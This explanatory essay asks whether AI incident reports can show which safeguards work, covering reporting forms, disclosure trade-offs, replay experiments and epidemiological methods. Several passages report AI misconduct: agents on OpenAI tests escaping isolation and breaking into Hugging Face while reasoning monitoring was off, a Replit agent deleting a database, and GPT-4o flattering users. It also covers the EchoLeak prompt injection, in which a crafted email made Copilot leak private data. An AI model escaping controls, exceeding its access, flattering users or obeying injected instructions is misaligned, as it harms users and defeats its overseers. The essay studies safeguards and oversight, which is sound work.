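Studies of car theft give some evidence that hiding a safeguard matters. Lojack is a concealed radio device that helps police find stolen cars. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1997), argue that it can protect all cars because thieves don't know which ones have it. In Mexico, Ford advertised which models had Lojack, and *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), the published version of Gonzalez-Navarro's study, found that 18% of the reduction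 in thefts was offset by more thefts of unprotected cars in other states. The invented example in the third row of the table above is much more pessimistic, with an equivalent figure of 84% (80 of 95). Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) also found no appreciable change in thefts elsewhere when police began guarding Jewish institutions in Buenos Aires.

Attackers may also take a while to adapt. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that developing a new way to exploit a software flaw takes a lot of work upfront. Mass attackers therefore put off developing new exploits, and prefer to use only one flaw in each version of a program. By this logic, a safeguard could keep its measured effect until enough targets use it that defeating it is worth the work. That supports acting on recent findings, but it also means a successful pilot is weak evidence about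 what happens after everyone adopts the safeguard.

### What publishing a finding gives away

People who want to defeat safeguards can also learn from a database that records which ones failed. People in computer security have argued about this problem for decades. An LSE blog post describes two options for someone who discovers a flaw in a program. Telling everybody at once lets users protect themselves but also alerts attackers who didn't know about the flaw. Telling the software company first gives it time to prepare a fix, but attackers who have already found the flaw can keep using it while users remain unaware.

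According to *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), full disclosure of vulnerabilities led to earlier attacks but didn't change their total number. If the same holds for AI, a developer that already has a fix loses little by publishing, while one that needs six months to develop a fix could expose its customers to attacks that would otherwise have come later.

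Swire (2004) argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that secrecy helps most against a first attack and much less when attackers can probe a system repeatedly and learn from the results. Anyone can send a public chatbot hundreds of messages to find out what it blocks, so publishing a general description of its filter probably gives attackers little new information. But a bank's threshold for checking an AI agent's payments is harder to discover if each failed attempt risks an investigation. Hardt and colleagues also don't think secrecy is a robust solution, because information leaks out and outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

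The most sensitive detail in an incident database may be which company has which safeguard. Researchers need this information to compare guarded with unguarded companies, but publishing it would reveal hidden safeguards and show attackers which companies lack them. A reasonable compromise would be to give researchers the company-level records in confidence and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of companies that use a filter. Attackers would then know that many targets are protected, but not which ones.

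Publishing a figure for a safeguard's effectiveness could also change that effectiveness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result from the 1950s showing that a public prediction can still come true if people's response to it never jumps. Suppose announcing that a filter is 75% effective draws enough attackers to push its effectiveness down to 60%, while announcing 60% would leave it at 66%. Some figure in between, perhaps 64%, would then remain correct after it is published. To find it, researchers would need to know how attackers respond to announcements, which is probably harder to measure than the effectiveness itself.

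### Harm without an attacker

In many AI incidents, nobody intends the harm. Deliberate misuse accounts for less than half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled, and much of the rest consists of errors, bias and badly planned uses. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong information about fares, nobody was trying to make it do so. If the airline had added a check of the bot's answers against its published policy, no one would have tried to get a wrong answer past it.

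Findings about such safeguards can still go out of date. Developers replace the underlying model, customers ask new kinds of questions, and the staff who review the answers may become careless once they trust the check. Lucas's argument applies here too, since the businesses in his example were trying to set their output sensibly, not to defeat the government's policy. But an airline can look for these changes by regularly testing the check on a sample of ordinary questions, though such a test would miss much of what a determined attacker might try.

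## Whether incident reports say which safeguards were in place

People who expect shared reports to show which safeguards work rely on the idea that an official report on a failed AI system could include much that a newspaper leaves out. The agent registry has been discouraging so far, since 390 of its 487 records don't include what happened to any safeguard. But those records come from public sources, so we can't learn much from them about what companies would write on a form with a box for safeguards.

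Even careful public accounts of an incident can leave out most of the information needed to assess the safeguards. EchoLeak was a flaw that let a crafted email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues used the public advisories to investigate its causes. Copilot's software didn't filter out the malicious email or stop the data from leaving, but the advisories don't describe how Microsoft had built those defences. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft then fixed the flaw, but investigators would need Copilot's activity logs and a record of how its defences changed to judge whether the fix was adequate.

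### What an analyst needs

To learn about a safeguard from a set of reports, an analyst needs at least the following:

- the AI system and its exact version
- the safeguards that were active at the time, or a clear statement that there were none
- what each safeguard did: whether it worked, failed, or ran normally while somebody got round it
- the exposure, such as the number of conversations or payments over the period
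- the dates on which the company added, changed or removed a safeguard
- what the company did afterwards

Failure and bypass are worth separating because they call for different remedies. A filter that crashed needs repair, but one that blocks a request in English and allows the same request in Welsh needs a better design.

The dates of changes to a system are easy to overlook. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI later wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Someone who knew only the dates of the complaints might have blamed the users or their questions. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a change log for every version, covering the model and the software around it.

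### What the forms include

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) include a title, a description, a date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people harmed. None of these fields covers safeguards. AIID also hosts several optional classification schemes, but its editors have applied them to only some records.

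Several bodies have proposed fuller forms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a report for CSET, proposes components for a compulsory scheme. The European Commission has published one template for high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's questions with the other two forms but don't clearly separate its two templates, so the table below puts both templates in one column. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has its own column because it goes into more detail about what their developers should report.

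California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, leaves the design of the incident report form to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law requires reports to include only the date, why the event qualifies as a reportable incident, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model.

| What an analyst needs | OECD criteria | CSET components | EU templates | EU code for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
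|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Optional | System and model cards | Yes | The model involved | Not required |
| Safeguards active | No field | Yes | None described | Only those that failed | Not required |
| What each safeguard did | No field | No field | Only "What went wrong with the system?" | Failures and bypasses | Not required |
| Exposure | Rough scale of deployment, optional | No field | None described | Not required | Not required |
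| Dates of changes to safeguards | No field | No field | None described | Not required | Not required |
| Corrective action | Optional | Yes | Article 73 requires it for high-risk systems | Yes | Not required |

No column covers the whole list. Only CSET's has a general question about the safeguards in place, and only the EU code's specifically covers whether they failed. A researcher would want both, because a list of active safeguards doesn't show which one failed to prevent the harm, and a list of failures omits any safeguard that limited the damage.

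The OECD's omission probably comes from how its team chose the criteria. They collected 88 candidates from four existing resources, including AIID and the OECD's own monitor. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that seemed to fill gaps. This is a sensible way to make a form compatible with older databases, but it favours what those databases already record. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want more information about causes and mitigations from organisations with privileged access.

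Only seven of the 29 criteria are compulsory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report can therefore be valid even if the field for the system's name and version is blank.

The question on the OECD form that comes closest to covering safeguards is an optional one about how independently the system can act, from only supporting a human to working with no human in the loop. But it is about the *maximum* level of autonomy. If an agent needs approval for payments but can send emails freely, a reporter who follows the wording would enter the higher level, and the record would omit the approval step for payments.

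CSET's list includes an entry for "exposed population size", which Dixon and Frase define as the number of people adversely affected. If a chatbot with 10 million users harms 50 of them, the company should enter 50. An analyst who mistook this entry for the number of people exposed, and used it to calculate a harm rate, would be dividing the number of people harmed by itself.

Dixon and Frase want companies to report near misses, partly because these could reveal what prevented the harm. But their category includes both cases where something intervened and cases where luck prevented the harm. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. That event shows a failure but no successful safeguard, whereas a car whose emergency brake stopped it in time would show both. One extra question about whether anything intervened would separate the two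 kinds of case.

Sidhu and colleagues' template for initial and follow-up reports includes an optional text box for limitations, safeguards and mitigations relevant to the incident. Reporters must mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, but the safeguards box has no such options, though they would help most there. A blank could mean that there was no safeguard, that the reporter didn't know of one, or that the reporter was in a hurry. A short list of safeguards, each marked "active", "inactive" or "unknown", would be quicker to fill in and much easier to count.

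### Who has to report, and what

As of October 2026, the main legal duties in the EU and the two US states are as follows.

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the systems | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
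| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California's |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No | Only as background to a serious incident | Only some deception by a model | As in California |
| Who receives the report | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A state office |

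An EU "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's narrower list covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it, if this leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

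Most incidents in the public databases would not meet California's definition. It would probably exclude the Replit agent's reported deletion of a company's database and a scam that cost one man $13,000. None of these laws requires anyone to report an ordinary attack that a filter stops. The official records will therefore contain few cases, almost all of them severe, and hardly any in which a safeguard prevented the harm.

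The EU has also delayed part of its scheme. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is a little unclear whether this delays Article 73. In the Commission's original proposal, the delay covered the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. If the final law kept that structure, Article 73's reporting duty formally began on 2 August 2026, but it would have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, because the rules that make a system "high-risk" don't apply until then. The duty for general-purpose models is separate and began in August 2025.

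California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, exempts individual incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out trade secrets. A total alone would not show which safeguards were active in any of the incidents.

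New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor's office announced the 72-hour reporting deadline in December 2025. An earlier version of the bill tied reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. New York adopted California's definition instead, so it will at least collect reports in a form comparable to California's.

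Wei and Heim describe Chinese rules, in force since 2023, that require providers of generative AI services to let users report problems and to report illegal content to the government. The reports to the government cover material the state prohibits, which may have little to do with whether anyone was harmed.

### Why a company might leave the box empty

Suppose a chatbot company accidentally switches off its self-harm filter for two days during an update, and a user comes to harm. Reporting "filter inactive because of our mistake" would give the family's lawyers their best evidence. If the filter had been running and a determined user got round it, the truth would be much less embarrassing. If the report form makes the filter's status optional, the company will probably fill it in in the second case and leave it blank in the first. The records would then make filters look less prone to company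 mistakes than they are.

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, medicines and dams. They found that these systems are usually designed either to help people learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them. Few do both, because the two purposes require opposite designs. If a voluntary system sends reports straight to a regulator that can impose fines, companies have good reason not to use it. Aviation addressed this by sending reports to NASA and offering pilots limited immunity. Wei and Heim suggest that AI might need separate systems too, such as a confidential one for companies to learn from and one for public complaints that can lead to audits.

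Confidentiality protects a company's reputation and trade secrets, but the company also needs immunity to reduce the legal risk of admitting a mistake. If a court can still order the company to hand over a confidential report, its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. However, immunity may take away one way for people who were harmed to hold the company responsible. A compromise would be to protect the report but let victims sue using other evidence.

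Most public reporters can't tell which safeguards were in place. Wei and Heim note that AIID's top contributors come mostly from civil society, and these people can seldom see a company's internal logs. Including more kinds of reporter does help find incidents. In an emergency department study that Wei and Heim cite, patients, families and risk managers helped identify events alongside medical staff. A study cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. But someone who receives a dangerous answer from a chatbot doesn't know whether a filter checked it.

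User reports can be combined with company logs. When OpenAI's users report a problem, they can include an identifier for the conversation, which lets the company find the corresponding logs. An incident form could include the same identifier. The user would describe the harm, and the company would add which filters ran and what each one returned. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep this kind of record, including the outputs of "classifiers and other guardrails", and share it with investigators on request.

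The logs of an incident may be deleted before anyone investigates it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business customers had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Short retention protects privacy, but harm can take months to come to light. It also biases which logs survive. If a filter flags a conversation, the company has a reason to keep the log for longer, whereas the log of a conversation that the filter wrongly lets through may be gone after a month. Investigators would then have better records of the filter's successes than of its failures, while newspapers are biased towards reporting failures.

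A company could store less private data by deleting the text of each conversation and keeping only the version numbers, the list of active filters and their results. Investigators couldn't reconstruct the conversation, but they could still tell whether a filter was on.

Dixon and Frase propose that an independent agency, modelled on the US body that investigates plane crashes, investigate serious AI incidents. It could find out which safeguards were in place and failed without relying on the company's own account. Its reports would probably be the best records of individual incidents. But because it would investigate only significant incidents, it would complete few investigations and, like the crash investigators, mostly study cases where safeguards failed.

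### Sharing in confidence

Companies may be more candid with people who keep the details private. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, runs a public collection on attacks against AI and a more private one. The public one, ATLAS, catalogues attackers' methods, such as poisoning a model's training data. Krawczyk and colleagues think companies can use it directly in their security work. ATLAS helps a defender anticipate an attack, but it doesn't show how often a given defence stops one.

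The more private scheme is AI Incident Sharing, which MITRE launched in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE considers organisations that do so for membership. Members receive protected, anonymised incident data that the public can't see, which gives companies a reason to contribute. However, outsiders can't check how many of the records state which safeguards were active. If anonymising the records removes the product and version, analysts also can't group failures of the same system.

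Open databases can attract very few reports. Anyone can contribute to the AI Vulnerability Database, but its website had 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports when Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed it.

Governments could require confidential reports instead. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) models its regime on those in civil aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens. AI providers would define in advance what counts as an incident and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. A prior definition would make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that an embarrassing event didn't qualify.

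*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, gives a more general reason to collect incident reports: many risks may become apparent only after a model's release. That is a good argument for having a reporting scheme even if it never measures how well safeguards work, which would require much more complete records.

### How complete the records would have to be

It is possible to work out roughly how many gaps are too many. Suppose two filters each have a large set of incident and near-miss reports. Among the reports that state an outcome, filter A held in 80% and filter B in 60%. The same share of each filter's reports, *s*, doesn't state the outcome. In the worst case for A, it failed in all of its silent reports and B held in all of its own. A then still comes out ahead only if:

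0.8 × (1 − *s*) > 0.6 × (1 − *s*) + *s*

This is true when the silent share, *s*, is less than one sixth. More generally, if the gap between the two filters is *d* (here 0.2), *s* must be less than *d* ÷ (1 + *d*). The largest possible *d* is 1, when one filter always held and the other never did, so *s* must always be below one half.

In the agent registry, 80% of reports lack this information. If outcomes were missing from that share of reports for each of two filters, no difference in their recorded success rates could show which had worked more often without some assumption about the missing outcomes. With 10% missing, a reporting scheme could show which filter worked more often if their recorded rates differed by more than about 11 percentage points. These limits allow for the worst case, which is unlikely, and an analyst with good reason to think that the missing outcomes resemble the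 recorded ones could accept more missing outcomes. But companies have motives for leaving particular answers blank, so that assumption needs evidence.

A regulator could check this without much work by drawing 100 reports at random and counting those that omit which safeguards were active or what each one did. If eight did, the true share would probably be below about 15%, which is low enough to compare filters A and B. The EU's AI Office is in a good position to try this as reports on general-purpose models accumulate, although it may take years to collect 100. It could publish the percentage without naming any company.

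If companies rarely left the safeguards out of their reports, that would show that the registry's gaps come from relying on public sources and that a reporting duty can fill them. If companies left them out about as often as journalists do, despite having full access to their own logs, adding more fields to the forms would be unlikely to help.

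## Whether an outcome can be attributed to a safeguard without an experiment

Even complete incident reports would show only what happened with the safeguards companies had. To judge a safeguard, someone still has to estimate how much harm there would have been without it. Investigators can examine a single incident and ask whether the safeguard would have changed the outcome. Analysts can also compare many incidents, using methods that epidemiologists use when they can't run a trial.

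### Finding the causes of one incident

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the method as a way to analyse the root causes of risks from AI systems.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills and an employee must approve each payment. A fraudster gets the money only if a fake invoice arrives, the agent accepts it and the approval step fails, either because the employee stops reading the invoices or because somebody turns on automatic approval. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that lead to an accident "minimal cut sets". This accident has two, one for each way the approval step can fail, and a reliable approval step would prevent both.

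The usual test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test can mislead when either of two failures would have been enough to allow the harm. If the employee had stopped reading the invoices and somebody had also turned on automatic approval, fixing either problem alone would not have prevented the harm, so neither would count as a cause. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a theory of causation by Halpern and Pearl that handles such cases. Under that theory, an investigator can test one failure while imagining that the other didn't happen. Both failures then count as at least part of the cause, and the company knows to fix both.

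Investigators can also use barrier analysis and change analysis to broaden and deepen their account of an incident, according to the introduction of the textbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*. In barrier analysis, they examine how every safeguard between the hazard and the victim performed. In change analysis, they compare the accident with an occasion when the same work went well.

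Ezell and colleagues adapt this kind of investigation to AI agents. They sort possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data, the training method, its standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
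- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good plan wrongly.

One incident can have causes in all three groups, and each cause suggests a different safeguard. If a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer could filter what the agent reads, or the customer could block the agent from suspicious sites.

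The framework also links each group of factors to the evidence that can test it. A change log can reveal system factors and the user's prompt can reveal contextual ones, but neither can reveal both. The model's written reasoning is relevant to all three groups, though Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Sometimes one record is nearly enough to identify the cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change in Grok's standing instructions.

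Public incident records rarely include the evidence needed to attribute an outcome to a safeguard. Mylius's *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents* uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. This could quickly turn up things to investigate across thousands of incidents. But if a report doesn't mention that a filter was off, any inference about the filter is a guess.

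Even a perfect investigation covers only one event. *Hazardous states and accidents*, an online essay, points out that an accident needs both a system in a hazardous state and unfavourable conditions. An agent with no approval step is in a hazardous state, but it might run for a year without receiving a fake invoice. The investigation can show that an approval step would have stopped one payment, but not how many such payments it would stop in a year, or how often a tired employee would approve one.

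### What OpenAI's investigation could establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies two safeguards that fell short. The isolation failed, and the software that monitors agents' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests, although OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work.

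OpenAI then claimed that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so this attack was easier to detect than an unfamiliar one would be. An alert also prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. If a monitor catches 95% of such events and staff stop 60% of those in time, the safeguard as a whole prevents 57% of them.

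OpenAI also ran an experiment after the incident, testing how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. That would make these safeguards more than 99% effective under test conditions that OpenAI chose. The experiment compares the model with and without the safeguards, a comparison the July logs can't provide, but it doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

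The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks an outside investigation should answer, including which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes would address the root causes. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

### Replaying a failure

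Rerunning a failure with one thing changed is a small experiment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that only such a rerun, or a method validated by such reruns, can justify saying that something in an agent's history made it fail. Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. For instance, an agent might skip a check before a failure but also skip it in most runs that succeed.

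Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test how well AI models diagnose failures. They simulate the back office of an online shop, in which agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. When an agent fails a task, another model reads the record, picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, makes the change and lets the original agent carry on, five times. It also replays the original action five times, because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. The score is:

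causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the correction and one of five without it, the correction is credited with raising the success rate by 60 percentage points. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on average, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

Canale and Soulis also let some of the models supervise live, with the power to replace one irreversible action before it happened, which is close to an approval step. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower live than afterwards on the same runs. So a good explanation of an accident doesn't guarantee a good safeguard. The agents in this study made honest mistakes, and live supervision might compare differently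 against an attacker.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) treats a published incident report as a claim that a particular hazard makes an agent cause harm more often. It tests the claim by running the agent in two copies of the situation. Both contain whatever made the harmful action attractive, but only one contains the hazard. If the agent causes harm in 8 of 20 runs with the hazard and in none of 20 without it, the claim is well supported. Developers can rerun the test on each new model. To test a safeguard, they would keep the hazard in both copies and switch the safeguard off in one.

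Replays can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's environment in 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies of a state always behaved alike, but in 9 of the 24 states they behaved differently from the original run. When the agent's tools failed more often, this happened in 20 of the 24. The saved copies left out the position in a stream of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, the restored copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

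It also isn't always possible to change just one thing. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately where feasible, and labelling the cause "unknown" if these tests don't isolate it. That seems wise, because retraining a model to work around a broken tool doesn't fix the tool.

*AIR* (2026) comes closest to testing safeguards that people derive from incidents. Its software writes a new rule for an agent after each incident. When the researchers switched off this rule-writing, incidents recurred significantly more often in later rounds. The rules therefore helped, at least in the researchers' tests of their own system.

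Replays show what a safeguard does in a reconstructed situation. To learn how often that situation arises, or how much harm the safeguard prevents among millions of users, analysts have to compare groups.

### Comparing reports before and after

In an invented example, chatbot platform A adds a filter against dangerous medical advice in July, and platform B doesn't. Between June and December, monthly reports of such advice fall from 40 to 36 on A and rise from 50 to 75 on B.

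The simplest method is to compare A with itself:

fall in reports = 1 − (after ÷ before) = 1 − 36/40 = 10%

This estimates the filter's effect only if nothing else that affects reports changed in between. That is a poor assumption for AI, because usage grows quickly and developers often release a filter and a new model together. The estimate can also mislead if A bought the filter because June was unusually bad. If A normally has about 36 reports a month, reports would probably have dropped back to that level anyway. The same problem arises when judging a software recall that followed a cluster of crashes.

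An interrupted time series uses many months of data to allow for a trend that was already under way. Suppose A's reports had been rising by 2 a month for the year up to June. Without the filter, we would expect:

expected reports in December = 40 + (2 × 6) = 52

The actual 36 is 31% lower than 52. In practice, analysts use data from all the months and estimate both the sudden drop when the safeguard is introduced and any change in the slope afterwards. The method suits events with a known date, such as a police takedown of a criminal website. It depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without the safeguard, which is doubtful if A launched a teenage version in September.

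Late reports are a particular danger with incident databases. If editors have so far added only three quarters of December's incidents, the final count will be 48 and the fall will shrink from 31% to 8%. An analyst could avoid this by counting, for every month, only the incidents added to the database within, say, 90 days of happening. But this rule would drop the many records that don't include the date of the harm.

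### Comparing with a platform that didn't change

The method called difference-in-differences uses B to estimate what would have happened to A. B's reports grew by half, so without the filter A's might have grown from 40 to 60. The fall is then:

1 − (36 ÷ 40) ÷ (75 ÷ 50) = 1 − 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 40%

Comparing the growth in A's reports with the growth in B's removes the effect of anything that influenced both platforms equally, such as growing press interest in bad medical advice. It assumes that, without the safeguard, A's reports would have grown in the same proportion as B's. Analysts can check whether the two grew at the same rate before July. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but still not proven.

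The estimate also depends on whether B's change is applied to A as a proportion or as a number of reports. B gained 25 reports a month. If A would otherwise have gained 25 too, it would have reached 65, and the estimated fall is 45%. The two methods can give very different results when the platforms differ greatly in size.

The comparison is also inaccurate if the filter affects B. Suppose 15 of B's 75 reports come from people who wanted dangerous advice and left A because of the filter. Without them, B would have had 60 reports, an increase of 20%. A's expected total would then be 48, and its actual total would be only 25% below that.

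A filter may also change how much harm the company notices. When it flags a conversation, staff may review the rest of that user's history and find problems they would once have missed. Suppose A now detects 1.5 times as many of its incidents as before. Its 36 reports then correspond to only 24 under the old level of detection:

1 − (24 ÷ 40) ÷ (75 ÷ 50) = 1 − 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 60%

This is a change in the reporting rate, one of the three factors in any incident count.

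| Method | Expected reports on A without the filter | Actual reports | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 40 | 36 | 10% |
| Interrupted time series | 52 | 36 | 31% |
| Difference-in-differences | 60 | 36 | 40% |
| The same, corrected for better detection | 60 | 24 | 60% |

The arithmetic is right in every row. The estimates differ because the analysts make different assumptions about information the reports don't contain. An outsider could work out the first three from a public database but would probably never learn the 1.5.

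Incident counts for single months also vary a lot by chance. If incidents happen independently, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% runs from about −7% to 66%, so the filter might have no effect. If the same four numbers were monthly averages over a full year before and after, the interval would narrow to 29% to 49%. The interval accounts only for chance, so the true effect could still fall outside it if an assumption about B or about detection is wrong.

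### Comparing deployments with and without incidents

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that incident reports could help show whether models that lack certain safeguards are disproportionately involved in harm. To judge this, an analyst also needs to know how common those safeguards are in cases where nothing went wrong.

In a collection of attacks on AI agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied, the malicious content reached the agent through an online service's response in 84.9% of the successful attacks. That share doesn't show that such responses are the most dangerous route, because 84.6% of all the tasks that the researchers could label used the same route. Adjusted for the type of attack, the odds ratio comparing this route with the other was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either is more dangerous.

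A case-control study starts with incidents and adds a comparison group that had none. Take 100 companies whose AI agent made a wrongful payment and 100 similar companies whose agent did not:

| | Had an approval step | Had no approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 20 | 80 |
| No incident | 50 | 50 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of having an approval step in the two groups:

odds ratio = (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 0.25

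When incidents are rare, this is close to the ratio of the harm rates, and it implies an effectiveness of 75%. Suppose the 100 incidents were the only ones among 100,000 companies, half of which have an approval step. Then 20 of the 50,000 guarded companies and 80 of the 50,000 unguarded ones had an incident, which is again a ratio of 0.25. If incidents are common, the odds ratio exaggerates the safeguard's effectiveness. If the 200 companies in the table were the entire industry, 29% of the guarded ones and 62% of the unguarded ones would have had an incident, and the effectiveness would be 54%.

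This design needs far less data than following 100,000 companies for a year, so it suits rare incidents. The hard part is finding a comparison group that represents the companies the incidents came from. A public incident database can't provide one because it only lists companies that had incidents. An insurer's customer list would work. Volunteers recruited at a security conference would be unusually likely to use approval steps, which would make approval steps look more effective than they are.

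The incidents also have to reach the analyst at the same rate with and without the safeguard. Suppose companies with an approval step disclose only half of their incidents, while the others disclose all of theirs. The true numbers would be 40 and 80 instead of the recorded 20 and 80. Correcting for this would raise the odds ratio to 0.5 and lower the effectiveness to 50%.

A test-negative design can account for underreporting if companies that underreport incidents underreport false alarms just as much. It compares confirmed incidents with false alarms that went through the same investigation. Epidemiologists use this design to estimate how well flu vaccines work. Among people who saw a doctor with similar symptoms, they compare vaccination rates between those who tested positive for flu and those who tested negative, so that everyone in the study is someone who goes to the doctor when sick.

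For the payments, an analyst could ask a forensic firm for every suspicious payment that companies sent it. Suppose 100 turn out to be real incidents, 20 of them at companies with an approval step, and 150 turn out to be false alarms, 50 of them at such companies:

odds ratio = (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.5

This gives the correct 50%, because companies with an approval step also referred only half as many of their false alarms. The method assumes that the safeguard has no effect on the number of false alarms, which could easily be wrong here, since a manager who approved a payment will probably recognise it later and not find it suspicious. If this halved the false alarms at companies with an approval step to 25, the odds ratio would be 1 and the safeguard would wrongly appear to have no effect. Database editors could support such studies by keeping the submissions they investigate and reject.

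### Comparing a deployment with itself

Careful companies differ from careless ones in ways that analysts can't fully measure. Self-controlled designs avoid this problem by comparing each deployment only with itself, at times when its safeguard was on and times when it was off. These designs need only deployments that had an incident, so an incident database could supply the data if it recorded the dates of incidents and of safeguard changes.

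Suppose 100 agents each had one incident in a year, and each had its approval step on for nine months and off for three because of maintenance. A useless step would leave about 75 incidents in the nine months and 25 in the three. If there were actually 50 in each, then:

1 − (50 ÷ 9) ÷ (50 ÷ 3) = 67%

If you compare the same company's incidents while a safeguard is on and while it is off for maintenance, the effect of bad management cancels out because it is present in both periods. But other conditions can change between the periods. If companies do maintenance in December, when fraudsters are busiest, the safeguard will look more effective than it is.

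The design fails badly if an incident affects whether the safeguard is on, which is common with AI incidents. A company without an approval step often adds one because its agent has just paid a fraudster. If all 100 companies did this, every first incident would fall in the unguarded period, and a useless approval step would look 100% effective. Analysts can therefore only use the design for safeguards that went on and off for reasons unrelated to incidents, such as a scheduled update or an outage.

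### Borrowing the reporting odds ratio from drug safety

Drug regulators have much the same problem as people who use AI incident databases. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. According to *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025), databases of these reports therefore can't provide true rates, so analysts look for combinations of drug and side effect that are reported more often than expected.

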